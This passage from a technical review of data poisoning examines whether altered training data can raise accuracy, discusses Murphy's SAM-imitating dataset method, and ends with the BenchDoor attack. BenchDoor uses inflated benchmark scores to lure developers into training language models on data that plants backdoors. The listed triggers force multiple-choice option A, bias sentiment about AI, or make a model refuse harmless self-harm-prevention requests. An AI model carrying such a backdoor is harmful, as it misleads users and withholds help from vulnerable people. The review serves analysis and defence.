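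Even with a good target, the adversary usually has to fix the altered data before training begins, while the effect of each example changes as the parameters change. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training data is altered. Let $g_V$ be the gradient of the held-out loss, $g_a$ the average gradient of the altered examples, and $g_o$ the average gradient that the same examples would have had in their original form. For a short training step with learning rate $\eta$, the alteration changes the held-out loss by approximately

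$$-\eta\,\alpha\,\big\langle g_V,\;g_a-g_o\big\rangle$$

compared with the same step on unaltered data. The altered examples help only if their gradients are more useful than the originals' gradients were. A small budget scales the benefit down, and the inner product has to remain positive for much of training, or the harmful steps will undo the helpful ones.

Gradients can change direction quickly. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, studied images that their owners had altered to make them useless for training. They trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images and compared its gradients on the clean and altered versions. Before training, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight methods of alteration. One method kept it at almost exactly 1 for the first three epochs, or passes through the training set, but by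 the tenth epoch it was close to zero for every method. These alterations were meant to make the gradients useless, so the results don't show how quickly a helpful alteration would lose its effect. However, Murphy also measured a drift in alignment between epochs in his own experiment.

Poison also often transfers badly to other architectures, which makes the task harder for an adversary who doesn't know the victim's network. One remedy is to compute the poison on many networks at once. Geiping and colleagues found that allowing for random shifts and flips of the images was as efficient as using a large collection of networks.

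Some harmful alterations transfer easily between networks. Liu and colleagues computed theirs using only a linear classifier, which took about 40 seconds for all of CIFAR-10. The alterations add a faint pattern related to the label, and networks learn the pattern instead of the content of the image. With every training image altered, accuracy on clean images fell from around 90 percent to between 13 and 20 percent on five architectures. Such a pattern works because many kinds of network will learn it. A helpful alteration may have to correct the errors of one particular network, just as the example at −7.4 corrected one particular sample, in which case there is less reason to expect it to transfer. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

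Processing images can also remove small changes. Strong JPEG compression raised the accuracy of networks trained on Liu and colleagues' altered images from about 13 to 77 percent. Such processing would presumably also remove some of the benefit of helpful changes that are equally faint.

### Little room above a strong baseline

In the two-class example, the learner had only ten examples per class, so its accuracy had room to improve. With $n$ examples per class, the cut typically misses the best position by about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which lowers accuracy by roughly $6/n$ percentage points on average. Poison can recover at most this loss, which is 0.6 points for ten examples per class and 0.006 points for a thousand.

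A large network that is already accurate also has more room to get worse than to improve. The ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 95 percent. An adversary could raise this by at most 5 points, and probably by less if some test images are ambiguous or mislabelled, but could lower it by 85 points before it reached the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. Developers already use methods such as shifting and flipping training images to improve accuracy, so an alteration with the same effect may add nothing.

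Training data can't supply everything a model lacks. Engstrom and colleagues beat the best earlier method by a smaller margin on MMLU, which tests knowledge, than on BBH, which tests reasoning. They suggest that choosing fine-tuning data may give more control over how a model reasons than over what it knows.

Small gains are also hard to measure. Liu and colleagues report two accuracies, 92.1 and 91.5 percent, for a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images under ordinary conditions. When they altered 10 percent of the images with their own method, which is designed to make data useless for training, accuracy was 93.0 percent. That is about one point higher, but the two clean figures already differ by more than half a point, so a single run can't establish a gain of that size. A 14-point drop in accuracy would be much easier to establish.

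### Lowering accuracy can be hard too

Lowering a neural network's accuracy with a small amount of poison is also difficult. Yu's slides compare several attacks with a poisoning budget of 3 percent. Flipping labels lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 percentage points. MetaPoison took 108 hours to compute and lowered it by 2.1 points, and the strongest attack in the comparison took 162 hours and lowered it by 5.5 points.

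One of the attacks, a "min-max" attack intended to lower a convolutional network's accuracy on handwritten digits, instead raised it from 99.1 to 99.6 percent, roughly halving the errors. The gain is more than four times the standard error of a single measurement on 10,000 test images, but the slides give only one figure, without the spread over repeated runs. Because the gain was accidental, it doesn't show that anyone can produce one on purpose.

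Unlearnable examples, which are images altered to protect them from unauthorised training, clearly show how much the budget matters. They greatly reduce test accuracy when every training image is altered, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) notes that these methods need to alter a large part of the training set, for example more than half. Liu and colleagues tested eight of the methods on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the images altered. The table compares their results with those of attacks that had smaller budgets but more freedom.

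| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Share of data | What the attacker may do | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight unlearnable-data methods | 10% altered | Make small changes, once, with correct labels | 91.5–93.0% |
| The same | 50% altered | The same | 88.7–90.6% |
| The same | 90% altered | The same | 70.4–82.5% |
| The same | All altered | The same | 9–30% |
| Gradient cancelling | 3% added | Use pixel values outside the normal range | 81%, from 95% |
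| Metagradients | 2.5% altered | Change pixels and labels freely | 78%, from 92% |
| Gradient inversion | 1% of each batch | See the parameters and compute new poison at every step | About 10% in three of four runs |

Liu and colleagues explain the first few rows by the clean images that remain. A network trained on only 40 percent of the clean images reached 88.6 percent accuracy, and adding the other 60 percent in altered form made almost no difference. If the gradients of the clean and altered images are at right angles, a training step lowers the clean loss by

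$$\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the altered share and $L_c$ is the loss on the clean images. The altered images slow the learning from the clean ones but don't reverse it. This explanation is only approximate, since the gradients start out well aligned and approach a right angle after several epochs.

Adding altered images to a small clean dataset raised accuracy in one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. A network trained only on the clean 10 percent of the images reached 68.8 percent accuracy, while one trained on those images and the altered 90 percent reached 74.8 percent. The original versions of the altered images would have raised accuracy by far more. Whether altered data count as raising or lowering accuracy can therefore depend on whether they are compared with the original data or with no additional data.

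A network can also learn something useful and still have low accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained entirely on unlearnable data and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. For one kind of unlearnable data, this raised accuracy to 70 percent, compared with 36 percent when they did the same with a randomly initialized network. For another kind, accuracy was only 34 percent, so some alterations do more lasting damage than others.

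The results for small budgets come from attackers with more freedom, and they vary with the experimental setup. Engstrom and colleagues report that gradient cancelling lowered accuracy only from 92 to about 91 percent in their setting. Pixel values may explain part of the difference. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to the normal range of pixel values on handwritten digits, the drop in accuracy from a 3 percent budget shrank from 9.6 to 5.9 points for a convolutional network, and by about half for logistic regression.

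The most extreme result comes from an attack close to the worst case. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) gave the attacker the model's current parameters at every training step and separate data from the same distribution. The attacker computed a harmful gradient, searched for images whose gradients resembled it as closely as possible, and added them to the batch. With 1 percent of each batch poisoned, three of four training runs diverged, leaving a small convolutional network no better than guessing. All the poisoned images had valid pixel values.

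This success depended on how the developer trained the model. When the developer used Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each step, the same attack only slowed training. At 1 percent poisoning, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.3 percent. At 20 percent, it fell to 62.1 percent, and the model took 22 epochs to reach it instead of four. The attack was also weaker when the poisoned images had to resemble real ones.

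Bouaziz and colleagues tested only harmful gradients. An adversary with the same access could presumably raise accuracy more easily than one who had to choose all the data in advance, because they could make corrections at every step. But they would have no method as powerful as making training diverge. In a preliminary test on a simple two-class problem, a single step with 10 percent poisoned data was enough to reduce a trained network's accuracy nearly to that of guessing. Making the steps as large as possible wouldn't produce a better model, because even a step in a helpful direction overshoots if it is too long.

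## What did the experiment with sharpness-aware poisoning find?

Murphy set out to imitate sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. SAM often produces more accurate image classifiers than ordinary gradient descent, but takes about twice as much computation. Murphy wanted to alter a dataset once, so that ordinary training on it would follow the same path as SAM without the extra computation each time.

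He compared altered data with the original data on five combinations of dataset and network, and only one showed a clear gain. His dissertation was not peer-reviewed, and limited computing power restricted the number and length of his training runs.

### Why flat minima might be better

Training usually ends near a minimum, a set of parameters from which small changes don't lower the training loss. Many minima fit the training data about equally well, but some are sharp, meaning the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away, and others are flat.

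Suppose a model has one parameter and its training loss has two minima. At a distance $d$ from the first, the loss is $50d^2$. At a distance $d$ from the second, it is $0.01+0.5d^2$. The first is slightly better on the training data. New data are a different sample, so the minima of their loss curve will be in slightly different places. If the curve shifts sideways by 0.1, the loss where the first minimum was rises from 0 to 0.5, while the loss where the second was rises only from 0.01 to 0.015.

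Another argument is that models at flat minima are simpler. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains, rounding off the parameters of a flat minimum doesn't harm the model's performance. The model therefore has a shorter description, and simpler models tend to do better on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who developed this argument in the 1990s, added that it works only if the minimum is about equally flat in every parameter.

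### Does flatness predict accuracy?

*Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) traces much of the interest in flatness to Keskar and colleagues, who observed in 2017 that training with larger batches tended to produce both sharper minima and larger errors on new data. Jiang and colleagues later compared many possible predictors of performance on new data and found that measures of sharpness correlated with it most strongly.

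In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised the basic objection that a network's sharpness can change without any change in its answers. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and its training loss is $(uv-1)^2$. The settings $u=v=1$ and $u=10,\ v=0.1$ give the same answer to every input, and both have zero loss. But the curvature in the steepest direction is $2(u^2+v^2)$, which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second.

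One remedy is adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each parameter changes in proportion to its size. By that measure, the two settings are equally sharp. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy better. It examined 56 vision transformers, a common type of image network, with ImageNet error rates from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. Adaptive sharpness had little correlation with error, and by one version of the measure, the flattest models tended to make the most errors.

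Their results for small convolutional networks are more relevant here, because Murphy used networks of that kind. Among 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, flatter ones did better within groups that shared data augmentation. Across all the groups, the rank correlation between sharpness and error was 0.30 by one measure and −0.36 by another. Sharpness often reflected the learning rate, which can help or harm accuracy depending on the task.

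More recent work also gives little support to a general rule that flatter minima do better on new data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with regularisation, including SAM, often reached sharper minima and yet did better on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that flat minima may do poorly when training data are scarce. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a simple model exactly and finds that whether ordinary training favours flatness depends on how noise is distributed across the labels.

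This evidence is compatible with SAM working. SAM seeks flat minima but could raise accuracy for some other reason, and Murphy's plan depends only on the gain in accuracy.

### How SAM takes a step

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the usual training objective with the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the parameters:

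$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta;D)$$

Here $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. In the one-parameter example with $\rho=0.1$, this objective is 0.5 at the first minimum and 0.015 at the second, so the second is better under this objective. Finding the highest loss exactly would be too slow for a real network, so SAM approximates it in two steps.

1. Compute the gradient on a batch $B$ and take a step of length $\rho$ uphill, to $\theta+\hat\delta$.
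2. Compute the gradient there, return to $\theta$, and use that second gradient for an ordinary downhill step.

In symbols, with $\eta$ for the learning rate,

$$\hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta;B)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta;B)\|_2},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\hat\delta;B)$$

Each update needs two gradients, hence the doubled cost.

Murphy quotes the general formula for the uphill step correctly but simplifies it incorrectly to $\rho\,|\nabla_\theta L|/\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2^2$, which loses the signs of the gradient's components and divides by the squared length. If the gradient is $(3,-4)$ and $\rho$ is 0.05, the correct step is $(0.03,-0.04)$. Murphy's formula gives $(0.006,\,0.008)$, which is a fifth as long and leads slightly downhill. The error may be only in the write-up, but if his code contained it too, he was imitating something other than SAM.

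Foret and colleagues tested SAM on a WideResNet, a wide variant of the ResNet, with 200 epochs of training and basic shifts and flips of the images. SAM reduced the error from 3.5 to 2.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8 to 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. They allowed ordinary training up to twice as many epochs because SAM needs more computation per epoch. SAM also led to flatter minima in their tests, where the curvature in the steepest direction was about 24 after ordinary training and 1 after SAM.

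Flatness may still not be the whole explanation. Foret and colleagues got better results by computing the uphill step separately for small groups of examples than for larger ones, although the original theory concerns the loss on the whole training set. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) tested several explanations for this and concluded that using fewer examples probably creates a better objective.

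### Altering the data to imitate SAM

If every ordinary gradient on the altered data equalled SAM's gradient on the original data, ordinary training would follow the same path as SAM. Murphy settled for making the gradients point in the same direction, using gradient matching. He wanted to influence all of training, so he computed his changes while a network was training, whereas Geiping and colleagues used a single finished network.

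1. Start with random changes to the pixels of every training image.
2. Draw a batch of original images and compute SAM's gradient $g'$ for the current network.
3. Compute the ordinary gradient $g$ for the same images with their current changes added.
4. Adjust the changes to reduce the mismatch $1-\langle g',g\rangle/(\|g'\|\,\|g\|)$, and repeat steps 3 and 4 up to $n$ times.
5. Update the network with $g'$, and go on to the next batch.
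6. When training is over, add the final changes to the images and train a new network on them with ordinary gradient steps.

The labels stay the same throughout. Each image has only one set of changes, which the algorithm adjusts again in every later epoch.

To choose the settings, Murphy tried 24 combinations on Fashion-MNIST with a ResNet-18, running each once. He chose 50 adjustments per batch, beginning at epoch 10, though he acknowledges that the differences between settings were small and noisy. He also tuned the learning rate and momentum for the original data with an equal budget, so that any advantage of the altered data wouldn't come merely from extra tuning. He then used the chosen poisoning settings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sometimes starting at a later epoch.

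### How large were the changes?

One of the chosen settings was an "epsilon" of 0. Murphy defines epsilon as a limit on the size of the changes to the images, and the 0 almost certainly means that he switched the limit off, although read literally it would mean that he left the images unchanged. His algorithm treats the step that enforces the limit as optional, and in a later experiment with "no epsilon" the changes grew throughout training.

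That experiment used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training. The overall size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, rose from 300 at the start to 1,063 after 30 epochs. If this total covers all the training images and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change to a pixel was

$$\frac{1063}{\sqrt{60{,}000\times784}}\approx0.155$$

or about 40 of the 255 brightness levels. If Murphy had first rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of 1, as programmers often do, it was about 12 levels. Geiping and colleagues allowed no pixel to change by more than 8. He doesn't report the size of the changes in the CIFAR experiments, where he used ten times as many adjustments per batch.

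An inspector might therefore have noticed the changes, though Murphy had no reason to hide them. The missing limit also matters because Murphy had introduced it to keep the loss on the altered images close to the loss on the originals. Matching gradients alone doesn't guarantee that both losses have their minima in the same place.

### The five comparisons

Murphy ran each condition five times and reported the average test accuracy with its standard error. The last column of the table gives the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, which is $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$ if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two averages.

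| Dataset and network | Original data | Altered data | SAM on original data | Gain from altering | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.64 ± 0.45 | 91.99 ± 0.15 | 91.99 ± 0.16 | +0.35 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 89.87 ± 0.24 | 90.88 ± 0.15 | 89.56 ± 0.29 | +1.01 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16 | 91.78 ± 0.41 | 91.16 ± 0.24 | 90.01 ± 0.25 | −0.62 | −1.3 |
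| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-16 | 70.08 ± 0.22 | 70.13 ± 0.42 | 67.27 ± 0.46 | +0.05 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 70.96 ± 0.78 | 72.31 ± 0.41 | 69.02 ± 0.37 | +1.35 | 1.5 |

Only the DenseNet gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. By a t-test, if altering the data made no difference, a gap that large would appear in about 1 in 100 comparisons, and the chance of seeing at least one in five comparisons would be about 1 in 20. This is reasonable evidence of an effect on that network, but the result needs repeating. The average gain over all five comparisons is 0.43 points, with a standard error of 0.25, which suggests a small benefit but doesn't establish one.

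Murphy reads the results more favourably. He counts improvements in three of the four CIFAR comparisons and calls those for DenseNet and WideResNet-28 meaningful. The WideResNet-28 gain is the largest in the table, but the runs on original data varied so much that chance could easily account for it. Elsewhere he writes that there is "no definite improvement" across datasets and models, but in the abstract he says that ordinary training "does find better minima" on poisoned data.

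The baselines were also low. Foret and colleagues' WideResNet of depth 28 reached 81.2 percent on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, ten points more than Murphy's. Murphy doesn't give the width of his network, so theirs may have been wider. They also shifted and flipped their training images, which Murphy discusses only as an extension of his method. A gain over a baseline of 71 percent might disappear once a developer made such routine improvements.

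### Did SAM's influence cause the gain?

SAM itself did worse than ordinary training in all four CIFAR comparisons. The shortfall was within the noise for DenseNet, but for WideResNet-16 it was 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 (3.7 standard errors) and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 (5.5 standard errors). Murphy suspects that SAM needed more epochs, but he trained the WideResNets for 200, which was enough for SAM to win comfortably in Foret and colleagues' tests. The mistaken formula or a badly chosen radius $\rho$ could also be the cause. Foret and colleagues selected $\rho$ from six values, while Murphy doesn't report the value he used.

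On CIFAR, networks trained on the altered data were between 1.2 and 3.3 points more accurate than networks trained with SAM, so the data did not reproduce SAM's path. Murphy suggests that the networks combined the benefit of sharpness-aware gradients with the faster progress of ordinary training. That is possible, but his comparisons don't rule out other explanations, such as a general benefit from making the images harder to memorise.

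To investigate the mechanism further, he trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and measured the sharpness of the minima by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These eigenvalues are large where the loss curves steeply, and they were similar for the original and altered data. When he plotted the loss along a line through both minima, it rose slightly faster around the one from the altered data. This was the only direct test of the claim in the dissertation's title that the method leads to flatter minima, and it found no sign of them.

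That test is only limited evidence against the method, though. The altered data barely lowered LeNet-5's validation loss compared with the original data, so there was hardly any improvement for flatness to explain. Murphy doesn't report sharpness for the DenseNet, the only network with a clear gain.

His measurements of the gradients are more damaging. Adjusting a batch of images usually reduced their mismatch with SAM's gradients to about 0.05, but in the next epoch he adjusted the same images to suit a network that had since changed. Murphy saved the network after 1, 5, 10 and 15 epochs and later checked how well the altered images matched SAM's gradients at those stages. The match got worse as the poisoning continued, and the finished dataset matched less well than the original images did.

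The method also had little to reproduce, because SAM's gradients were close to the ordinary ones. When Murphy trained LeNet-5 with SAM on original images, the average mismatch between the two never exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Small differences can add up over thousands of steps, but a method must be accurate to reproduce them, and this one lost accuracy as it went along.

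The best evidence that the changes had some useful structure comes from a comparison with random noise. Murphy added normally distributed noise of the same overall size, 1,063, to the original MNIST images. Validation loss was higher with the noise than with his altered images throughout training. With the noise, it also began to rise after about 24 epochs, a sign of overfitting, while with the altered images it kept falling for all 30 epochs.

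This makes it unlikely that the altered images behaved just like noisy ones. But it doesn't show that the useful structure came from SAM, because changes computed from any gradient would probably differ from random noise in other ways too. A more revealing control would run the same algorithm with the ordinary gradient as its target instead of SAM's. If that worked equally well, the improvement wouldn't depend on SAM.

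### When would the data pay for themselves?

Murphy measures cost in backpropagations, the calculations that produce a gradient. Ordinary training needs one per batch and SAM needs two. By his count, making the altered data takes two per batch for SAM plus one for each of the $n$ adjustments, so it costs as much as $n+2$ ordinary training runs. After that, each run on the altered data costs the same as an ordinary run. For $k$ runs, the altered data are cheaper than SAM if

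$$(n+2)+k<2k,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k>n+2$$

With two adjustments per batch, the data break even after 4 reuses. With 50, the number Murphy used in his main experiments, they break even after 52. He says that the adjustments often settle after as few as two, but that is hard to reconcile with his choice of 50 over 25, because if they had settled after two, the extra ones would have changed nothing.

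The true break-even point could be higher. Each adjustment requires a gradient with respect to the parameters, then a second calculation of how that gradient depends on the pixels. If each adjustment takes as much computation as three backpropagations, the break-even point rises to 8 reuses for two adjustments and 152 for 50. Starting at epoch 10 of 100 lowers Murphy's own figure for 50 adjustments from 52 to 47. But by his count, his search over 24 settings would have taken about as much computation as 900 ordinary training runs, if every batch received all its adjustments. Other users could avoid most of that if his settings worked for them too.

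A developer tuning a model might well train it 100 times. With 50 adjustments, the total computation would equal 152 ordinary runs, compared with 200 for SAM. But nobody knows whether data made with one learning rate help at another. Murphy also hopes to reuse the data across architectures, but reports no test of training one network on data made with another. The damaging attack by He and colleagues was designed to cope with changes in architecture, starting parameters and training algorithm.

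All these calculations assume that SAM is the alternative. In Murphy's CIFAR experiments, ordinary training on the original data took less computation than SAM and was more accurate. Altering the data never saves computation compared with ordinary training, so only better accuracy can justify it. For the DenseNet, a developer would use as much computation as about 50 extra training runs to gain one percentage point.

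### A cheaper way to imitate SAM

Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, had already tried to make ordinary training behave more like SAM by duplicating examples, without altering any images. They attribute SAM's success to the way it learns easy and difficult features at more even speeds, whereas ordinary training learns the easy ones first and relies on them heavily. They prove that SAM learns more evenly in a simple two-layer network.

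In the same simple setting, they prove that strengthening the difficult feature in the data by the right factor makes an ordinary gradient step point in the same direction as a SAM step. The right factor changes from step to step, so their method, USEFUL, can only approximate the effect with a fixed dataset.

1. Train a network for a few epochs.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
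3. Add one extra copy of every example in the cluster with the higher average loss.
4. Start again from the beginning and train on the enlarged dataset.

On CIFAR-10, pictures in the easy cluster tend to show the whole object with little background. In the difficult cluster, the object is often small or partly outside the picture.

Nguyen and colleagues report that USEFUL lowered test error on five image datasets, both with ordinary training and with SAM. It did considerably better than duplicating random examples, so the benefit didn't come just from training on more images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training found flatter minima on the enlarged dataset than on the original, by both measures of sharpness they used.

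This is stronger evidence than Murphy's that a change to clean training data can raise accuracy. USEFUL also takes much less compute than Murphy's method. It duplicated about 30 percent of CIFAR-10, so each training run took 1.3 times as long as usual, compared with twice as long for SAM. It therefore saves time over SAM from the first run, apart from the few epochs needed to find the clusters. By Murphy's count, his data would take less total compute than USEFUL's on CIFAR-10 only after about 13 reuses with two adjustments per batch, or 173 reuses with 50 adjustments per batch.

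An outsider could copy the technique more easily than Murphy's because it requires no special images. But adding 15,000 duplicates to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is a poisoning budget of 23 percent, which is a lot of data to slip into someone else's training set. A developer who routinely removes duplicates would also undo the effect.

### Other objectives and possible repairs

Murphy's general statement of the problem allows many objectives besides sharpness. In his experiments he mainly sought a flatter minimum, indirectly, by reducing the mismatch between gradients, and he hoped this would also raise accuracy. The method could therefore fail if the gradients didn't stay matched, if matching them didn't produce a flatter minimum, or if a flatter minimum didn't improve accuracy.

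As a first alternative, he proposes aiming directly at a lower loss, which would remove the dependence on flatness. He warns that the loss must fall on the original data as well as on the altered data. Engstrom and colleagues' metagradients could in principle show which way to change each pixel.

Murphy's other suggestions, which he did not test, would change what the model learns in ways that test accuracy may not show. Altered data could keep a network's weights from growing rapidly, as a regularisation penalty does. Leaving out or modifying some examples could reduce an unwanted bias. Altered data could also make it harder to extract private records from the finished model, although he notes that practical use would require a formal guarantee. Several of these aims could be combined in one objective.

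The existing method most urgently needs a way to stop later epochs from undoing earlier work. Murphy proposes matching SAM's gradients at several stages of training at once, so that the algorithm would penalise a change that helped at one stage but harmed another. He gives a similar procedure for using several networks together, which might also help the data work on unfamiliar architectures. Both would require more computation. With five networks and 50 adjustments per batch, making the data would take as much computation as about 260 ordinary training runs, and the data would have to be reused that many times for the total computation to match SAM's.

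## Can a gain on a benchmark carry a backdoor into a model?

Wu and colleagues studied an adversary who uses a higher benchmark score to persuade a developer to train on data that also plant a backdoor. This adversary needs only the higher score, whereas Murphy wanted a model that did better on unseen images and had no victim. Their attack, BenchDoor, raised the score and planted a working backdoor in all 30 configurations they tested. But most of the largest gains came from leaked test questions or from a cue that gave away the answers. The experiments also don't show that the poisoned data were any better than the same data without the poison.

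### Why developers train on outside data

Many benchmarks come with an official training split, a set of examples much like the test questions, and developers often fine-tune on it. Other groups publish datasets to improve a particular skill. Some of the most popular contain questions with long worked solutions, which teach a language model to reason step by step before it answers. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists six such datasets. The most popular, OpenThoughts-114k, was downloaded about 76,000 times a month, though nobody knows how many downloads led to a trained model.

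Training a model on a dataset and testing it is much easier than reading the dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions in 3 hours and 20 minutes on four GPUs, and a full evaluation took about another hour. Checking the solutions by hand would take far longer, since each can run to thousands of words, so a developer may rely on the benchmark score instead.

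### How leaked test questions inflate a score

Test-set contamination means that benchmark questions, or close variants of them, are in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. A web crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. A fine-tuning dataset may contain material taken from the benchmark, or a developer may add the questions on purpose.

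*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a wider definition of contamination, which also covers training examples drawn from the same distribution as the test, such as another split of the same benchmark. Fine-tuning on an official training split therefore counts as contamination. I would keep this separate from training on leaked test questions, because practice questions can teach a skill that carries over to new questions, while leaked questions may teach only their own answers.

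In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that included the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the text contained up to 3,162 copies of the test set. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the score, but the score jumped at around 100 copies, which made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training text.

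They then made two altered versions of the problems, one with only the text reworded and the other with only the numbers changed. Models trained on as many as 316 copies of the test set solved almost none of the altered problems, just like models that had never seen it. The leaked questions had raised the score without improving performance on new ones. However, these models were far too small to solve competition problems they hadn't seen, and a larger one might learn something useful from 5,000 worked solutions.

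In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested larger models, with 7 billion parameters, that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They measured how much more accurate each model was on the original questions than on reworded ones, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. The result was 18.7 percentage points for training on the test set and −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, for training on the legitimate training split. Only two models were trained on the legitimate split.

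Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded questions fails to detect contamination when the model has trained on the reworded ones. Such models scored 9.1 points lower on the originals than on the rewordings, so they appeared uncontaminated. Newly written questions of the same kind exposed the leak, because the models scored 33.4 points higher on the rewordings than on these. New questions are therefore the better check, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee an uncontaminated test set.

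Contamination can inflate scores while barely changing how models rank. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by accuracy on the original questions and again by accuracy on the reworded ones. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This does little to help a developer decide whether to use a dataset, because that decision depends on how much the developer's own model improves.

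Deliberate contamination can also escape detection while raising scores by up to 15 percent, as Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues found in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024).

### How BenchDoor works

The adversary in BenchDoor publishes a benchmark, a training dataset or both, and has no other influence on the developer. The developer fine-tunes a model on the data and then measures its score. Nobody tells the developer which examples are poisoned, what the trigger is or what it causes.

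Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Score}(M_{\text{FT}},B)-\text{Score}(M_{\text{base}},B)>0\quad\text{and}\quad \text{ASR}(M_{\text{FT}},T)\ \text{is high}$$

$M_{\text{base}}$ is the developer's baseline model, $M_{\text{FT}}$ is the model after fine-tuning, and $B$ is the published benchmark. $T$ is a set of new inputs that contain the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs in $T$ on which the model does what the adversary wants. Wu and colleagues don't set a threshold for a "high" ASR.

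They tested five scenarios, which differ in what the adversary controls and how the developer uses it.

- **Poisoned training data.** The adversary poisons a training dataset and leaves the test set alone. The developer trains on one and tests on the other, as good practice requires.
- **Direct reuse of the test set.** The adversary poisons the test set, and the developer trains on it.
- **Rewritten test questions.** The adversary again poisons the test set, and the developer trains on new examples that a language model has generated from it.
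- **Rewritten and filtered test questions.** The developer also removes generated examples that closely resemble the test set.
- **Control of both sets.** The adversary poisons the training data and plants a shared cue in the training and test sets. The developer keeps the two sets apart.

Wu and colleagues ran each scenario on three tasks with two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the backdoor made the model choose option A. On TweetEval, which asks whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative, it made the model label texts about AI as negative. On FalseReject, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests on sensitive topics, it made the model refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or overdoses.

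The share of poisoned examples was 5 percent for MMLU, 10 percent for TweetEval and 2 percent for FalseReject. In the scenario with poisoned training data, that came to 1,000 examples each for MMLU and TweetEval, and 266 for FalseReject.

The table gives the gain in percentage points for Qwen and then for Gemma, with the range of attack success over all three tasks.

| Scenario | MMLU | TweetEval | FalseReject | Attack success |
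|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data, untouched test set | 2.3 / 3.6 | 17.4 / 20.6 | 37.3 / 36.4 | 91.67–100% |
| Direct reuse of the test set | 40.3 / 46.0 | 49.5 / 53.2 | 22.1 / 19.4 | 87.33–100% |
| Rewritten test questions | 35.4 / 39.5 | 32.6 / 42.8 | 20.2 / 19.2 | 94.33–100% |
| Rewritten and filtered test questions | 34.8 / 39.5 | 30.0 / 42.1 | 20.5 / 17.5 | 90.33–100% |
| Control of both sets | 36.4 / 43.8 | 41.9 / 46.8 | 29.9 / 14.8 | 82.33–100% |

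All 30 gains are positive, and attack success ranges from 82.33 to 100 percent.

### Which gains reflect a better model?

Only the first row uses a test set that the adversary hadn't touched and the developer hadn't trained on. The gains there range from 2.28 to 37.26 points and are the best evidence that fine-tuning improved the models. But a higher FalseReject score only means that a model refuses fewer harmless requests, which could also happen if it became less likely to refuse harmful ones.

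Repeated training on the test examples could also explain the near-perfect scores. When the developer trained directly on the test set, both models scored between 98.98 and 100 percent on MMLU and TweetEval. Wu and colleagues had repeated each test example four times to make the training set large enough, and they trained for two epochs, so each model went through every test example eight times. Such a score is almost no guide to how the model would do on new questions.

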